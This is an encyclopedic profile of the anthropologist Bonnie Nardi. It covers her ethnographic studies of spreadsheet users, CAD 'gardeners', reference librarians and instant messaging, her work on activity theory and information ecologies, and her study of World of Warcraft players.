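# Bonnie Nardi: anthropologist of technology

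## How did an anthropologist come to work in computer laboratories?

Bonnie Nardi is an American anthropologist who studies how people use computers. She did early fieldwork in villages in New Guinea and Western Samoa, then worked for most of two decades at technology companies, mostly in Silicon Valley. She finished her teaching career at the University of California, Irvine, where she is professor emerita. Her work matters to debates about automation because much of it concerns the people who keep supposedly automatic systems running. She and Hamid Ekbia coined the word "heteromation" for one version of this, the extraction of economic value from free or low-cost labor in computer networks.

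Her method is ethnography, which means studying people by observing, joining and interviewing them where they live, work or play. Anthropologists are best known for doing this in small communities far from home. Nardi did it in offices, homes, hospitals, libraries, laboratories and online games, according to a short biography that SIGCHI (2013) published with its awards. SIGCHI is the main professional body for her adopted field, human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them.

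### Why technology companies wanted anthropologists

Human-computer interaction (HCI) began without anthropologists. In *Machinery for managers*, Schirvar traces the field's first theoretical foundation to a project at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in the decade after 1973. The researchers there, like AI researchers of the period, drew on information-processing psychology, which treats the mind as a system that takes in, stores and transforms information.

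The young field of human-computer interaction relied on psychological theory and laboratory experiments, as Nardi recalls in *Appropriating Theory*, a memoir chapter, and it was mostly interested in usability, meaning whether a person can operate a product. It paid less attention to usefulness, meaning whether the product helps with anything the person wants to do, partly because laboratory experiments are poorly suited to studying it. Timing volunteers on an assigned task shows how well the software supports that task, but researchers have to leave the laboratory to learn whether people would choose to do that task with that software on an ordinary working day.

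By the late 1990s PARC had whole teams of anthropologists. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) introduced them with a short film in which two men grow increasingly frustrated as they try to make double-sided copies on a state-of-the-art Xerox machine. Other companies wanted to know more about their customers than they could learn from market research. In Times Higher Education's *They're watching you*, the anthropologist Allen Batteau argues that the questions asked limit what companies can learn from a survey or focus group. As an example, the article reports that Intel's anthropologists found that people in China, where education is highly valued, saw computers as a hindrance because the web offered so many distractions.

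Nardi made the case in similar terms while working at Apple. In First Monday's *Spreadsheet Anthropologist*, an interview of 1996, she remarked on how often companies launch a product without knowing what buyers will do with it, or whether anyone will use it. Union politics in a school or the placement of a home office could decide the fate of a technology, and an anthropologist was likely to notice such things. A few years later she described the anthropologist's "bag of tricks" to ITBusiness.ca as long conversations and a lot of watching, followed by an attempt to distill the results. (The interviewer glossed ethnography as "the description of races of men", which gives some idea of how exotic the job looked to the computer trade.)

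Testimony about what companies gained from this research comes largely from anthropologists and from journalists who interviewed them, so it is weak evidence of commercial value. Nardi has never claimed that good products depend on such research. Dan Bricklin thought of the personal-computer spreadsheet in a business-school class in 1978, and Nardi concedes that the world's most popular everyday software mostly came from hunches like that one. In the ITBusiness.ca interview, she claimed a narrower role. Some users know exactly what they want and find a programmer to build it, but others can describe their problems at length without having a product in mind. She saw work for somebody who could listen to this second group and extract a design.

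### Simulated villages and real ones

Nardi took her first degree at the University of California, Berkeley. She received her doctorate from UC Irvine in 1977, according to its faculty page *Bonnie Nardi*. She was already using computers for her dissertation, *Demographic Aspects of Lineage Exogamy in Small Populations*. Lineage exogamy requires people to marry outside their own descent group, which could leave some members of a small population with few possible partners. Her dissertation was a microsimulation, a computer model that represents each person's birth, marriages and death to show what happens to the group as a whole. Nardi enjoyed combining the formal methods of computer science with what she called, speaking to ITBusiness.ca, the "really sticky human problems" of anthropology. But she thought she was a little ahead of her time, and to get a job in anthropology in the late 1970s,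 she had to do something very different.

Nardi spent a postdoctoral year in Western Samoa and published on population. Her own list of publications shows one more piece on simulation, a 1980 chapter about using it to predict social and cultural change. The next three titles have no apparent connection to computing: an article on how anthropologists explain population (1981), another on the goals behind decisions to have children (1983), and a chapter on infant feeding and women's work in Western Samoa (1985).

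Nardi's village work in New Guinea gave her habits of observation that she carried into offices. She told First Monday that even a small village there had its musician, its coffee and cacao traders, its sorcerer and its self-serving politician, and that each contributed something different to the community. She later saw much the same among office workers who used spreadsheets. She also counted the villagers' "slit gongs" as advanced technology. These were hollowed tree trunks that villagers struck with a stick to send coded news of meetings and funerals over miles.

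### Leaving the tenure track

In the mid-1980s Nardi gave up a tenure-track job in anthropology because she was drawn to personal computers. She had followed the machines from Apple, Osborne and Radio Shack since 1980, and writes that she "sensed the earthquake" they would become. She was living in Silicon Valley and wanted to study what was going on around her, but anthropology at the time had no interest in technology "unless it was an ancient stone axe", as she joked in a statement for the University of York's *Professor Bonnie Nardi*.

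Nardi also disliked anthropology's insular jargon, its rather negative attitude and its relentless critique of race, class and gender at a time when she was excited about something else. She was happier with a subject she could approach positively, and she says she lacked the fortitude to keep attacking enormous problems over which she had little control. This may surprise readers who know only her later books, which sharply criticize the technology industry. She says she has since acquired some of that fortitude, which she credits partly to maturity.

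These are Nardi's own recollections, the earliest recorded well over a decade after the event. They agree on the main point but are probably too hard on anthropology. In the memoir, Nardi describes the discipline's "total lack of interest" in digital technology, but she told ITBusiness.ca that a small minority of anthropologists did care about technology, and PARC found enough of them to form teams. It might be fairer to say that an anthropologist who wanted to study computers in 1985 had better prospects in a company than in a university department.

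### Reasoning software and the Space Station

When Nardi moved to industry, she first worked in artificial intelligence, at IntelliCorp, an AI company in Mountain View, California. Ciccarelli and Nardi's *Browsing Schematics* (1988) lists this affiliation. She had been writing about AI since at least 1986. AI at the time consisted largely of knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from facts and rules that people have written down about a subject.

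In 1986 and 1987 she published, with different co-authors, on two techniques for such programs. The first was model-based reasoning, in which the program works from an explicit description of how the parts of a device connect and behave, so it can trace a fault to its source. The second combined "multiple worlds" with "truth maintenance". A program with multiple worlds can explore several sets of assumptions side by side. Truth maintenance records which conclusions depend on which assumptions, so that the program can withdraw those conclusions when an assumption fails.

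The 1988 paper is closer to Nardi's later work because it is about the person using the intelligent system. NASA's Johnson Space Center was funding tools to build interfaces to AI software on the planned Space Station, and the users would be astronauts, test engineers and flight control engineers. Ciccarelli and Nardi worked on how to find the right diagram, a small, practical part of the problem. Engineers diagnose faults using schematics, drawings that show how components connect. Nobody yet knew how many the Space Station would need, but a nuclear power plant had about 2,000 in its working set. NASA engineers told the pair that they moved among four levels of detail, from the whole system down to a single component, and that they also needed separate mechanical, electrical and thermal views.

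The test case was the thermal bus, the station's heat transport system. The software arranged the schematics as a branching graph in which each node stood for one drawing and its "children" showed parts of it in more detail. Even this example had 36 drawings, possibly too many to browse quickly. So the user began with a query, such as a request for every drawing that contained Evaporator-1, and the browser hid most of the others.

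A person who sees only the matching drawings can lose track of where they belong in the system, so Ciccarelli and Nardi put some of the non-matching drawings back. The main subsystems stayed in every graph as landmarks, and the larger drawings that contained the matches were also shown. When the user refined a query, the graph kept the matches from the previous one so that its shape didn't change too abruptly. Matches appeared in large bold type and landmarks in small italics.

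The paper reported early results and is now interesting mostly for its assumptions. NASA wanted intelligent systems to automate work that people did by hand. Ciccarelli and Nardi accepted that aim but added that it would be critical for humans to understand the system and take control when necessary. In their example, an astronaut is investigating a condenser that has lost capacity, and the software infers that a drawing of the relevant subsystem would probably help. They also observed that tools shape what developers think of building. Developers who are given a tool for cascading menus will start to build them, for better or worse. It is impossible to tell which author contributed which idea, but an interest in what tools lead people to do runs through Nardi's later work.

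### Four industrial laboratories

Nardi told ITBusiness.ca that Hewlett-Packard Labs in Palo Alto was her way back into research. She moved there between 1988, the year of the IntelliCorp paper, and 1993, when by her own account she was doing ethnographic studies in the company's HCI group. The move was probably early in that period, since her first studies of spreadsheet users came out in 1990. The only other anthropologist in the building, who worked in a product group, gave her an article on activity theory, a Soviet school of psychology that became the theoretical basis of most of her later work.

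By 1996 Nardi was at Apple. The interview quoted above, published on May 6 of that year and cataloged by the journal as Valauskas and Nardi (1996), *FM Interviews*, introduced her as an Apple researcher. While there, she co-authored a software patent known as the '647. Apple later used it in litigation, and she had to testify at several depositions. Nardi writes that she had no idea anyone would use the patent that way, and that she no longer believes in software patents.

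After Apple, Nardi worked at AT&T Labs for about four and a half years and then at Agilent Technologies, also in Palo Alto. She probably moved to Agilent between late 2000 and early 2003. If she left Apple no earlier than May 1996, she cannot have left AT&T much before the end of 2000. She had been at Agilent for a year and a half when she gave an undated interview to ITBusiness.ca, and she started at Irvine in about 2004, so she probably joined Agilent by early 2003.

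Corporate research suited Nardi unexpectedly well. The laboratories let her publish, and she told the University of York that she was surprised by how welcoming computing was to studies of people using technology. She did miss the background she shared with other anthropologists, to whom she had never had to define ethnography or explain why anyone would read Claude Lévi-Strauss, the French theorist of kinship and myth. Her colleagues in HCI were computer scientists, psychologists and artists, and she found that they had no such shared reading.

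### Return to Irvine

Nardi returned to UC Irvine, where she had earned her doctorate, and stayed for 14 years. Seven students completed PhDs under her there, according to the university's *Professors Alfred Kobsa and Bonnie Nardi Retire*. Her research covered video games, social media and technology's place in society. She retired in 2018. Several pages written before then, including her own home page, still describe her as a current faculty member.

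Nardi received most of her formal honors late in her career. In 2013 SIGCHI elected her to its CHI Academy, an honorary society for HCI researchers. In 2014 Umeå University in Sweden gave her an honorary doctorate for her long collaboration with its informatics department, according to the ceremony booklet, *2014 Årshögtiden Högtidsskrift* (2014). A paper on instant messaging that she published in 2000 while at AT&T won a Lasting Impact Award in 2018, and SIGCHI (2020) named her and Ronald Baecker of the University of Toronto recipients of its Social Impact Award.

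She has continued to publish in retirement. The bibliography page *Bonnie A. Nardi* lists at least 177 papers between 1986 and 2025. The most recent ones are about post-growth HCI, which starts from the view that economies and the technologies people design for them should not depend on endless growth.

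## What did Nardi learn from watching people use computers at work?

Nardi's first published studies of office workers were about spreadsheets. She did them at Hewlett-Packard Labs with James Miller, a colleague in the human-computer interaction department. They wanted to know how people who couldn't program managed to build working applications, and found that much of the answer was help from other people. Researchers at the time thought of the spreadsheet as a program for one person working alone, and Nardi and Miller admit in *An Ethnographic Study of Distributed Problem Solving in Spreadsheet Development* that they had thought so too when they started.

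### Spreadsheets as group work

Nardi interviewed 11 spreadsheet users in their offices and homes and looked through their spreadsheets on the screen with them. The transcripts ran to about 350 pages. Most of the 11 were not programmers but had used spreadsheets for three to five years. Nearly all the spreadsheets in their workplaces were the work of more than one person. Nobody had organized this collaboration, and people just asked somebody they knew for help. They regularly said that "we" had built a spreadsheet.

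Nardi and Miller sorted users into non-programmers, programmers and, between them, "local developers", who know one or two applications well, are willing to read the manual and become the person colleagues ask for help. In one example, "Betty" is the chief financial officer of a start-up with eight employees and "Buzz" is a programmer who works on its product. Betty builds the spreadsheets herself, including the formulas and the colors and shading that make them readable. Buzz adds a graph or a complicated formula when she reaches the limit of what she knows, and his code has to fit into her program. In a conventional software project, Buzz would have written all the code after Betty explained what she needed.

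Colleagues shared knowledge of the business in the same way. "Laura", the controller of an equipment manufacturer, prepared the annual budget and looked for odd swings from month to month. Some had a good explanation, such as an expensive trade show in a month when sales were low. She then gave the spreadsheet to her manager, "Jeremy", who adjusted figures that looked wrong to him and added a page comparing the budget with the current year's estimate. They could do this work without having to explain details such as trade shows to a programmer.

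Nardi and Miller (1990) partly credit the software's design. Users write formulas to express the relations between numbers, and the grid lets them arrange and see their data. From this, they concluded in *The spreadsheet interface* that software for end-user programming, meaning programming by people who are not professional programmers, should offer a limited set of carefully chosen operations that suit the user's task. A general-purpose language offers far more, but an accountant has to learn a lot of it before doing anything useful.

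Miller had doubts about the method at first. In a later note on *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, another paper from the project, Miller recalls complaining to Nardi that "it's only one subject!" and thanks her for her patience. The complaint was reasonable, even though the project interviewed 11 people. Those interviews can show that colleagues build spreadsheets together and how they divide the work, which was worth knowing in 1990, when Nardi and Miller could find no earlier research on the subject. But they can't show how common this is, especially since Nardi found her informants by referral. People recommended as active users may well have more helpful colleagues than people who struggle alone. Nardi and Miller also call this division of labor "arguably better" than the traditional one, but they did not measure how many errors the finished spreadsheets contained.

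### Gardeners and gurus

Nardi next looked for the same pattern among users of computer-aided design (CAD) software, which engineers and architects use to draw circuits, machine parts and buildings. *Gardeners and Gurus* (Gantt and Nardi, 1992) reports on interviews with 21 users and three managers at seven companies, the smallest a three-person architecture office.

CAD users adapt their software by writing macros, short programs that carry out a series of commands. A user who is tired of adding centerlines to circles by hand can write a macro that draws both and put it on a menu. Most people would rather not write macros. Seven of the 21 users were ordinary end users, and four of those had never customized anything. The other three made simple changes, such as putting a new value into an existing macro. They relied on local developers for the rest.

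At one engineering firm, two engineers were designing a lamp lens and wanted an easy way to draw parabolas, which their software lacked. They understood the mathematics but couldn't write macros, while the firm's macro expert, "Mark", didn't know the mathematics. They looked up the formula in a standard engineering book, and Mark simplified the software's macro for ellipses until it drew parabolas.

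More importantly, Gantt and Nardi found that three of the seven companies had made this kind of help an official part of someone's job. One big corporation called the people who helped its mechanical engineers "gardeners", because it wanted to "grow productivity". Its electrical engineers had "gurus". These people tested useful macros, distributed them to the whole group and looked out for new tools. All six that Gantt interviewed had started as ordinary users. Gantt and Nardi thought this was an advantage, because a drafter who takes up programming needs to learn only the computer science that applies to drafting, while a programmer would find it harder to learn how a drafting office works.

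Some managers thought that having a gardener wasted someone who could be working on the product. Full-time gardeners also risked losing touch with the work they supported, so Gantt and Nardi suggested that some might rotate out of the job occasionally. Not every expert wants to help, either. "Steve", an electrical engineer whose colleagues came to him about simulations, joked that he and his partner "try not to answer their questions".

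Gantt and Nardi concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs. This is an informed opinion, since they compared no figures for output with and without gardeners, and many of the people they interviewed were gardeners or local developers, who were likely to think well of the role. Their advice to software companies has firmer support because it follows from what users did. The designers' slogan "Know the user!" didn't fit these offices, which had no single type of user. A good product needed simple functions for people like the lamp engineers and a real programming language for people like Mark, who would pass on the benefits.

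Nardi drew on both studies in *A Small Matter of Programming*, her 1993 book arguing for end-user programming. The spreadsheet work suggested that people with no training will program if the language is small and close to their own task. The CAD work showed how much further they get with an expert nearby. Some researchers at the time hoped to spare users from writing programs by having the computer infer them from examples. Gantt and Nardi objected that this approach assumed users would never learn much and had nobody to ask.

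### What reference librarians do

Vicki O'Day, Nardi's co-author on the next project, came from computer science. At Hewlett-Packard Labs she built software for finding information and did ethnographic studies of people searching for it, according to OCLC's *Information Ecologies and Digital Libraries*.

In the mid-1990s there was great enthusiasm for software agents, programs that would carry out tasks such as searching on a person's behalf. Nardi and O'Day (1998), in *Application and implications of agent technology for libraries*, recall that critics had called the claims made for these agents vague and dreamy. Nardi and O'Day decided to look first at human agents who were good at the job, and analyzed data from two studies of reference librarians. They published the results in 1996 as *Intelligent Agents: What We Learned at the Library*.

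Nardi and O'Day's main finding was that a librarian works out what the client is trying to do before searching for anything. This understanding, which includes the client's preferences, constraints and surroundings, guides the whole search. Clients see little of this work. Nardi and O'Day observed that librarians deliberately make the job look easy as part of the service, which may help explain why other people thought it would be easy to automate.

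The medical librarian Laura Zick built on their work in *The Work of Information Mediators* (2000). In her example, a physician calls to ask about a herb that a patient is taking for depression, "St. something". The librarian asks whether the information is for the physician or the patient, because a physician will want clinical journals and a patient will want plain language. She also asks how many years to cover.

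Then she searches MEDLINE, a database of medical articles. Combining the physician's own words, "herbs" and "depression", produces only one article, which is irrelevant. She tries the much broader "alternative medicine" and gets 5,847 results, ten of which also concern herbs. A couple of those mention St. John's wort, and one gives its botanical name. Searching for that name leads her to "antidepressive agents", the heading the database's indexers used for such articles. She narrows the search and weeds the results down to 12 useful articles, then finds one more in another database.

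In 1996 Nardi and O'Day argued that libraries should stop treating human and software agents as competitors for the same role and should design work so that each did what it was good at. That June they and Edward Valauskas made the point more bluntly in the *Christian Science Monitor*, under the headline "Put a Good Librarian, Not Software, in Driver's Seat". Some of the contrast between librarians and software is now out of date, because today's chatbots can ask what a question is for, which the search software of 1996 could not do. Zick, who wanted librarians to market themselves better, thought it was only a matter of time before software could handle simpler reference questions.

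### Information ecologies

The librarians reappeared three years later in the book *Information Ecologies*. Nardi and O'Day (1999) complain there that people tend to talk about technology as something either to accept without question or to reject outright, and that neither attitude leaves them much to decide. Nardi and O'Day wanted a way of talking about technology that gave ordinary users some choices.

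In the book's fourth chapter, Nardi and O'Day define an information ecology as "a system of people, practices, values, and technologies in a particular local environment". Examples include a library, an intensive care unit and a self-service copy shop. A cash machine doesn't qualify because it is an isolated service, but the bank office behind it does because the people there have relationships with one another and a history with their tools.

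Nardi and O'Day use the comparison with biology as a metaphor to draw attention to several features of such places. The parts depend on one another, so a change in one part can fail if the others stay as they were. If a school sets new goals in mathematics but keeps its old tests, its teachers will go on teaching to the tests. A healthy ecology also has many kinds of people and tools, which helps it survive change. People and tools "coevolve", each adjusting to the other without ever reaching a perfect fit. A school that gets an Internet connection, for example, will have to decide several times what to do with it.

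Ecologists call a species "keystone" when the whole system depends on it to survive, like the marram grass whose roots hold the sand in place on the Indiana dunes. In an information ecology, the keystone species is often a person who helps others use the tools or explains one group to another. This work tends to be unofficial, and companies often introduce new technology without considering who will do it. Nardi and O'Day found an exception in the newspaper. Farallon Computing, which made network products, had hired a former cocktail waitress and a former social worker for technical support because it thought computing was easier to teach than patience.

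The last feature is locality. The same computer may serve as a catalog in a library and a payroll machine in a small business. Its designers can't decide how it will be used in each place, so Nardi and O'Day argue that users have a responsibility to do so.

"Cultivating Gardeners", one of the book's case studies, describes homegrown expertise in CAD offices. "Carol" and "James" were drafters at the same large corporation. Carol liked to check a drawing until every specification was right, so that the factory would not have to scrap parts. James liked to see what he could make the computer do. He became a gardener, explaining the drafters' frustrations to the computer department and the department's standard configurations to the drafters. In the book's terms, he was a keystone species. If the company had replaced him with a faster workstation, Carol would have had to learn to write macros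 or do without them. Coevolution also occurred at companies like this one, where frustrated users wrote macros, managers noticed how much time the macros took and created a job, and the people in that job produced standard macros for everyone else.

Gantt and Nardi described most of this in 1992 without any ecology. The metaphor mainly adds a warning that an organization may depend heavily on someone who looks peripheral. But it also makes it easy to forget that a drafting office, unlike an ecosystem, has someone in charge who can give orders to the others. One CAD user had never customized anything because his manager, who insisted on keeping the established conventions, did not allow it.

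### How far does local action reach?

Nardi and O'Day wanted people to speak up about technology in the places they knew, such as their workplaces, their children's classrooms and their doctors' offices. They were answering critics such as Jacques Ellul, the French writer who described technology as a vast system with its own momentum. They thought Ellul was so pessimistic because he studied only whole systems, which one person has no way to influence. An anthropologist who looks at a small group can usually find something to change.

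But people in a small group rarely make their own software. "Warren", a full-time guru who supported seven electrical engineers, was the kind of person the book's hopes depend on, with skills, time and official backing. He told Gantt that he couldn't do much with most of his tools for designing circuit boards because the people who wrote them tried to protect users too much, and he envied colleagues whose system let them change anything. He could act locally only where the software company had allowed for changes.

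Nardi and O'Day conceded that technologies such as cars, which rely on a broad infrastructure, resist adaptation to local circumstances and "will continue to bedevil us". They responded by widening "local" to mean wherever a person has influence, which covers more for a head of state than for a schoolchild. This makes the advice easier to defend but less informative. Of course I can act where I have influence, but knowing that brings Warren no closer to better tools. Nardi and O'Day also hoped that other people would notice and copy good local practice. That can happen, but it is slow, and a company is free to ignore it.

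Gantt and Nardi's earlier advice seems more useful here. They asked software companies to build in macro languages for the gardeners and to hire local developers as consultants on their manuals. Both measures give users more say, but the companies have to agree to them.

### Apple's agents and the '647 patent

At Apple, Nardi gained some experience of this from the company's side. She worked with Miller and David Wright on software that recognized items such as phone numbers in ordinary text and let users act on them from within the document. The three described the work in *Collaborative, Programmable Intelligent Agents* (1998). The agent was modest, in that it identified useful items but left the user to decide what to do with them. In 2001 Nardi, Wright and Henry Lieberman published a chapter on training such agents to recognize new kinds of text from examples, an approach she had been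 rather unenthusiastic about in 1992.

This work led to the '647 patent, which Apple later took to court. Nardi quotes the journalist Dan Rowinski, who in 2012 called the patent "a big bludgeon" for bullying everyone else into subservience. She rejects software patents because she thinks they let rich companies hold off newcomers in court, so that a few firms dominate and better designs have trouble reaching the public. She had helped to create the invention but had no say in how Apple used the patent, which is a hard case for anyone who puts much faith in local influence.

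### Instant messaging

Nardi's best-known paper from AT&T Labs is *Interaction and Outeraction* (2000), a study of instant messaging in the workplace that she wrote with Steve Whittaker and Erin Bradner. "Outeraction" is their word for what people do to get in touch and keep a conversation going, such as finding out whether a colleague is free to talk, as distinct from the information they exchange in it. Like the librarian's questions to the physician, this work is easy to miss if one looks only at the information exchanged.

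Nardi and Miller presented their spreadsheet study at the conference on computer-supported cooperative work in 1990. UC Irvine reports that the conference later gave the paper its Lasting Impact Award.

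## What did activity theory add, and what did Nardi find in World of Warcraft?

Nardi had studied office workers for several years before she found a theory she liked. At Hewlett-Packard Labs, a fellow anthropologist gave her an article in which Kari Kuutti applied activity theory to information systems. In her memoir, Nardi recalls starting it in an "ordinary desultory way" and then snapping to attention. Kuutti argued that researchers should study what people are doing with technical systems and why. Nardi was already doing that, but she felt that anthropology lacked shared, well-developed concepts for it.

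The memoir dates this to 1993, but her bibliography includes a 1992 conference paper that compares activity theory with its rivals. Kuutti's article came out in 1991, so she probably read it that year or the next.

### How the theory works

The roots of activity theory are in the work of Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that culture and society do more than influence the human mind: they produce it. People first manage a mental task together with others and only later on their own. Vygotsky's student Alexey Leontiev built on this idea and made activity the basic concept. Clemmensen, Kaptelinin and Nardi (2016), in *Making HCI Theory Work*, define an activity as a purposeful, social interaction between a "subject", who acts, and an "object" in the world. (Victor Kaptelinin, of Umeå University, has been Nardi's main collaborator on the theory.)

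The object is what the activity is for, and it gives a definite shape to some need or desire. Tools, signs and other people stand between the subject and the object and affect what the subject does, which activity theorists call mediation. A hammer mediates between a carpenter and a nail. Susanne Bødker, who brought the theory to human-computer interaction in the late 1980s, concluded that people act *through* a computer rather than interact with it. Mediation can also have unwanted effects, such as when a very useful program reduces its users' privacy.

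Leontiev distinguished three levels of activity. Nardi explains them in *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* (2010), her book about the online game World of Warcraft, using the example of a novelist at a computer. The novelist wants to express herself, and the novel is the object that motivates the activity. To write it, she carries out actions, such as devising a storyline or revising the manuscript, each with a conscious goal. The typing she does while revising is an operation, a habit that needs no attention.

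The same behavior can move from one level to another. If the novelist develops carpal tunnel syndrome and switches to a voice system, entering words becomes a conscious action until she is used to it. If after many years she writes only for the money, financial security replaces the novel as the object, and writing becomes an action. Someone who timed her typing would notice the first change but probably not the second.

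Leontiev mostly described individuals. In 1987 the Finnish researcher Yrjö Engeström extended the theory to groups by adding the community, its rules and its division of labor. He also looked for "contradictions", or conflicts between parts of such a system, and treated them as the source of change.

### Why people and things are not equal

Nardi learned activity theory by editing a book about it. She wrote to Kuutti and Bødker, who helped her find contributors, and Kaptelinin put her in touch with Russian scholars. The book, *Context and Consciousness* (1996), presented activity theory as a common vocabulary for studying computer use in context. Researchers could use shared terms such as "object" and "mediation" to compare a hospital with an engineering office without starting afresh each time.

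Ten years later, Kaptelinin and Nardi argued in *Acting with Technology* that people and things are not equal agents. They were responding to actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science associated with Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, which describes people and things in the same terms, as actors in a network. In activity theory, an activity starts from a need or desire. A word processor has neither, so only the novelist using it can be the subject of the activity.

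Nardi later cited the 2006 book for the view that technology has a powerful agency which people do not strictly control. A thing can have effects that nobody intended, and it can also carry out its designers' intentions, as software does when it enforces a rule. Nardi values actor-network theory for emphasizing this agency when other social theories ignore technology, but she does not accept its tendency to merge the human and the nonhuman.

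### The quarrel over theory

Many designers doubted that they needed any of this. Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, argued that a theory should help people who design software for groups to describe a workplace, talk about it, draw inferences and build something. Halverson, a researcher at IBM, thought activity theory was strongest at helping designers talk about a workplace, because it "names well". But Halverson also warned that the theory "both binds and blinds" the people who use it, since names that direct attention to some things hide others.

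One of Halverson's examples came from a study of customer support at Hewlett-Packard. An employee told the researchers, who used activity theory, that a tool called InstaNote put up a big yellow screen nobody could miss, while the chat tool's little window got hidden. The researchers drew a design lesson from this remark. Halverson preferred distributed cognition, Edwin Hutchins's theory of how information changes form as it passes between people and instruments. A researcher using it would have looked closely at what appeared on the screen, and might have spotted the problem even if the employee had never mentioned it.

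The designer Tom Erickson read a draft of Halverson's essay and responded with a poem that begins "Theory weary, theory leery". Nardi (2002) printed it in full in her reply, *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson*. She conceded a good deal to Erickson, including that careful ethnography is sometimes all a project needs. But she thought that facing every new case "in riotous detail" without concepts would be just as wearying as too much theory. She used anthropology as a warning because, in her view, it had made little theoretical progress in 150 years and had produced a jumble of interesting but unsatisfying accounts.

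She also objected to distributed cognition for the same reason she objected to actor-network theory. Hutchins's followers speak of human and nonhuman "cognitive agents", and Nardi called this a category error, because cognition includes awareness and judgment. An artifact can carry information, or process it as a furnace responds to a thermostat, but it does not interpret anything. Halverson denied that the theory equates people with artifacts. The disagreement was partly about what "cognition" means. Hutchins had defined it as a kind of computation, and in that sense a cockpit instrument can take part in it. Nardi is right that this definition leaves out imagination, but someone redesigning the instrument may not need a definition that includes it.

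Whether the theory has led to better products is a harder question. Nardi concedes that most popular software began as somebody's hunch, but she offers two answers in her memoir. The first is that theory has helped with complicated systems whose designers had time for research. In Denmark, Jakob Bardram's group designed hospital software around activities instead of files, so that staff could save an activity and resume it on another computer. Kaptelinin built an experimental desktop that kept track of everything a user needed for a project, though it never became a product.

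Her second answer is to ask what would happen if designers based far more software on careful study. She finds many everyday applications frustrating and disrespectful of privacy, and thinks people keep using them because everyone else does, as she does with Microsoft Word. She may be right, but her argument is hypothetical, as she says herself, and she blames the market for the lack of successes. She also reviewed the 84 researchers in the CHI Academy and judged that 53 of them, or 63%, had done work with a clear commitment to theory. That is decent evidence that the field honors theory, but little evidence about the software.

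Clemmensen and colleagues looked at the record more systematically. They found 416 publications in HCI journals and conferences that used the term "activity theory", of which 320 were full papers. Only 109 of those made substantial use of it. They sorted these by main purpose:

| What the researchers used activity theory for | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpreting observations or experiments | 41 |
| Developing concepts | 30 |
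| Guiding design | 17 |
| Building a new analytical tool | 16 |
| Examining the theory itself | 5 |

(The review also gives the fourth figure as 17, but only 16 brings the total to 109.)

Clemmensen and colleagues conclude that HCI researchers adapt and develop theory as well as borrowing it. The third row matters most for the quarrel with Erickson. Only six of the 17 design papers reported a concrete system, and the review lists a lack of practical guidance among the theory's weaknesses. Two of the three reviewers were also leading advocates of the theory, and their sample includes no one who tried the theory and gave up. Even so, the numbers support Halverson's judgment fairly well. Activity theory has been most useful for describing and discussing what people do with computers.

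### Three years in Azeroth

Nardi's longest test of activity theory was a study of play. In the spring of 2005, some of her undergraduates gave a presentation about online role-playing games, and that December she opened a World of Warcraft account. Players guide animated characters through a fantasy world called Azeroth, where they complete quests and fight monsters. Nardi did not expect to like the game, because she considered video games a waste of time and had tried to keep her children away from them.

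She meant to play for a few months before starting interviews, but this phase of the research lasted until October 2008, and she played about 20 hours a week. Her main character was a priest, whose job is to heal other players during a fight. She belonged to a "guild", or club, of about 200 members that she calls Scarlet Raven. Its members included a truck driver, an architect and a firefighter. She and her students also conducted around 200 formal interviews, most of them face to face.

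Anthropologists call this method participant observation, and in the game it was mostly participation. To study raids, in which 10 to 40 players attack powerful monsters together, a researcher had to play well enough to be useful. Guild members knew about her research but showed little curiosity about it. In 2012 Nardi, Tom Boellstorff, Celia Pearce and T. L. Taylor published a handbook on this kind of research, *Ethnography and Virtual Worlds*.

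Nardi spent August 2007 in China, which had more players than any other country. Many played in Internet cafes, where they could talk to people beside them as well as in the game. Lindtner, Nardi and colleagues (2008) therefore analyzed their play as a hybrid of physical and digital collaboration. Nardi's early impressions, which she gave to reporters, were that Chinese players tended to choose a more challenging version of the game and used fewer add-on programs (Cheung, 2008, *UC Irvine given $100,000 to study WoW players*). They also talked more about how the game looked, while Americans more often played with their families (Axon, *UC Irvine to compare WoW players from America, China*). These contrasts are tentative, since Nardi acknowledges knowing far less about China than about North America.

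### Play, work and addiction

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on how rewards shape behavior offers an obvious explanation for why people keep playing World of Warcraft. Animals and people are slowest to give up a habit when its rewards are unpredictable, and many of the game's rewards are. A monster may drop a rare piece of equipment less than 10 percent of the time, and players then roll virtual dice to decide who gets it. A Canadian player who was studying the psychology of addiction pointed out to Nardi that gambling works on a similar principle.

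Nardi accepts this but thinks it leaves out most of the experience. To explain the rest, she turned to the American philosopher John Dewey, whose *Art as Experience* (1934) treats aesthetic experience as something people do in ordinary life, not only in museums. An activity qualifies if its steps are satisfying in themselves and lead through distinct phases to a satisfying end. Taking a character through a varied series of quests to a new level can qualify, if the player enjoys the quests, but pulling the handle of a slot machine doesn't, because it has no phases. Dewey also thought such experience connected people to a community.

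Activity theory explains an activity by its longer-term aim, or object. The players' object was to become better at the game, and they wanted equipment mostly for that purpose. A guildmate of Nardi's called the game "baseball in elf costumes". When Nardi gave early talks that stressed community, a player in the audience told her she had left out the most important thing, mastery.

Mastery could look a lot like work. Raids started on time, and players used add-on programs to measure how much damage or healing each of them contributed. Scarlet Raven posted detailed statistics after every raid. One student left his guild because weaker teammates meant that "I could not do my job". Once a guild had mastered a dungeon, its members said it was "on farm status" and went back mainly for the loot. Some people found the early levels so tedious that they bought a ready-made character. One of Nardi's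 guildmates, who had lost his job at Home Depot, sold his warrior for $900 and lived on the money for a month. (Nardi later came to regard some unpaid activity in games as labor.)

Dewey's test explains why the same quest can be play for someone who values the steps and drudgery for someone who values only the result. But this makes the account hard to refute, because if a player is bored, one can say the experience was not aesthetic for that player. A designer cannot use the test to predict who will enjoy what.

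Nardi's research also leaves the question of addiction open. "Windsong", a member of Scarlet Raven, wrote that he had stopped buying other games because his achievements in World of Warcraft lasted and he could share them. Playing with others, he added, was the reason "I can't stop playing this game". That sounds like Dewey's aesthetic experience and a little like compulsion, and it could easily be both. Nardi's evidence comes mainly from people who were still playing and willing to talk about it, so it is good evidence of what they enjoyed but can't show how many players the game harmed.

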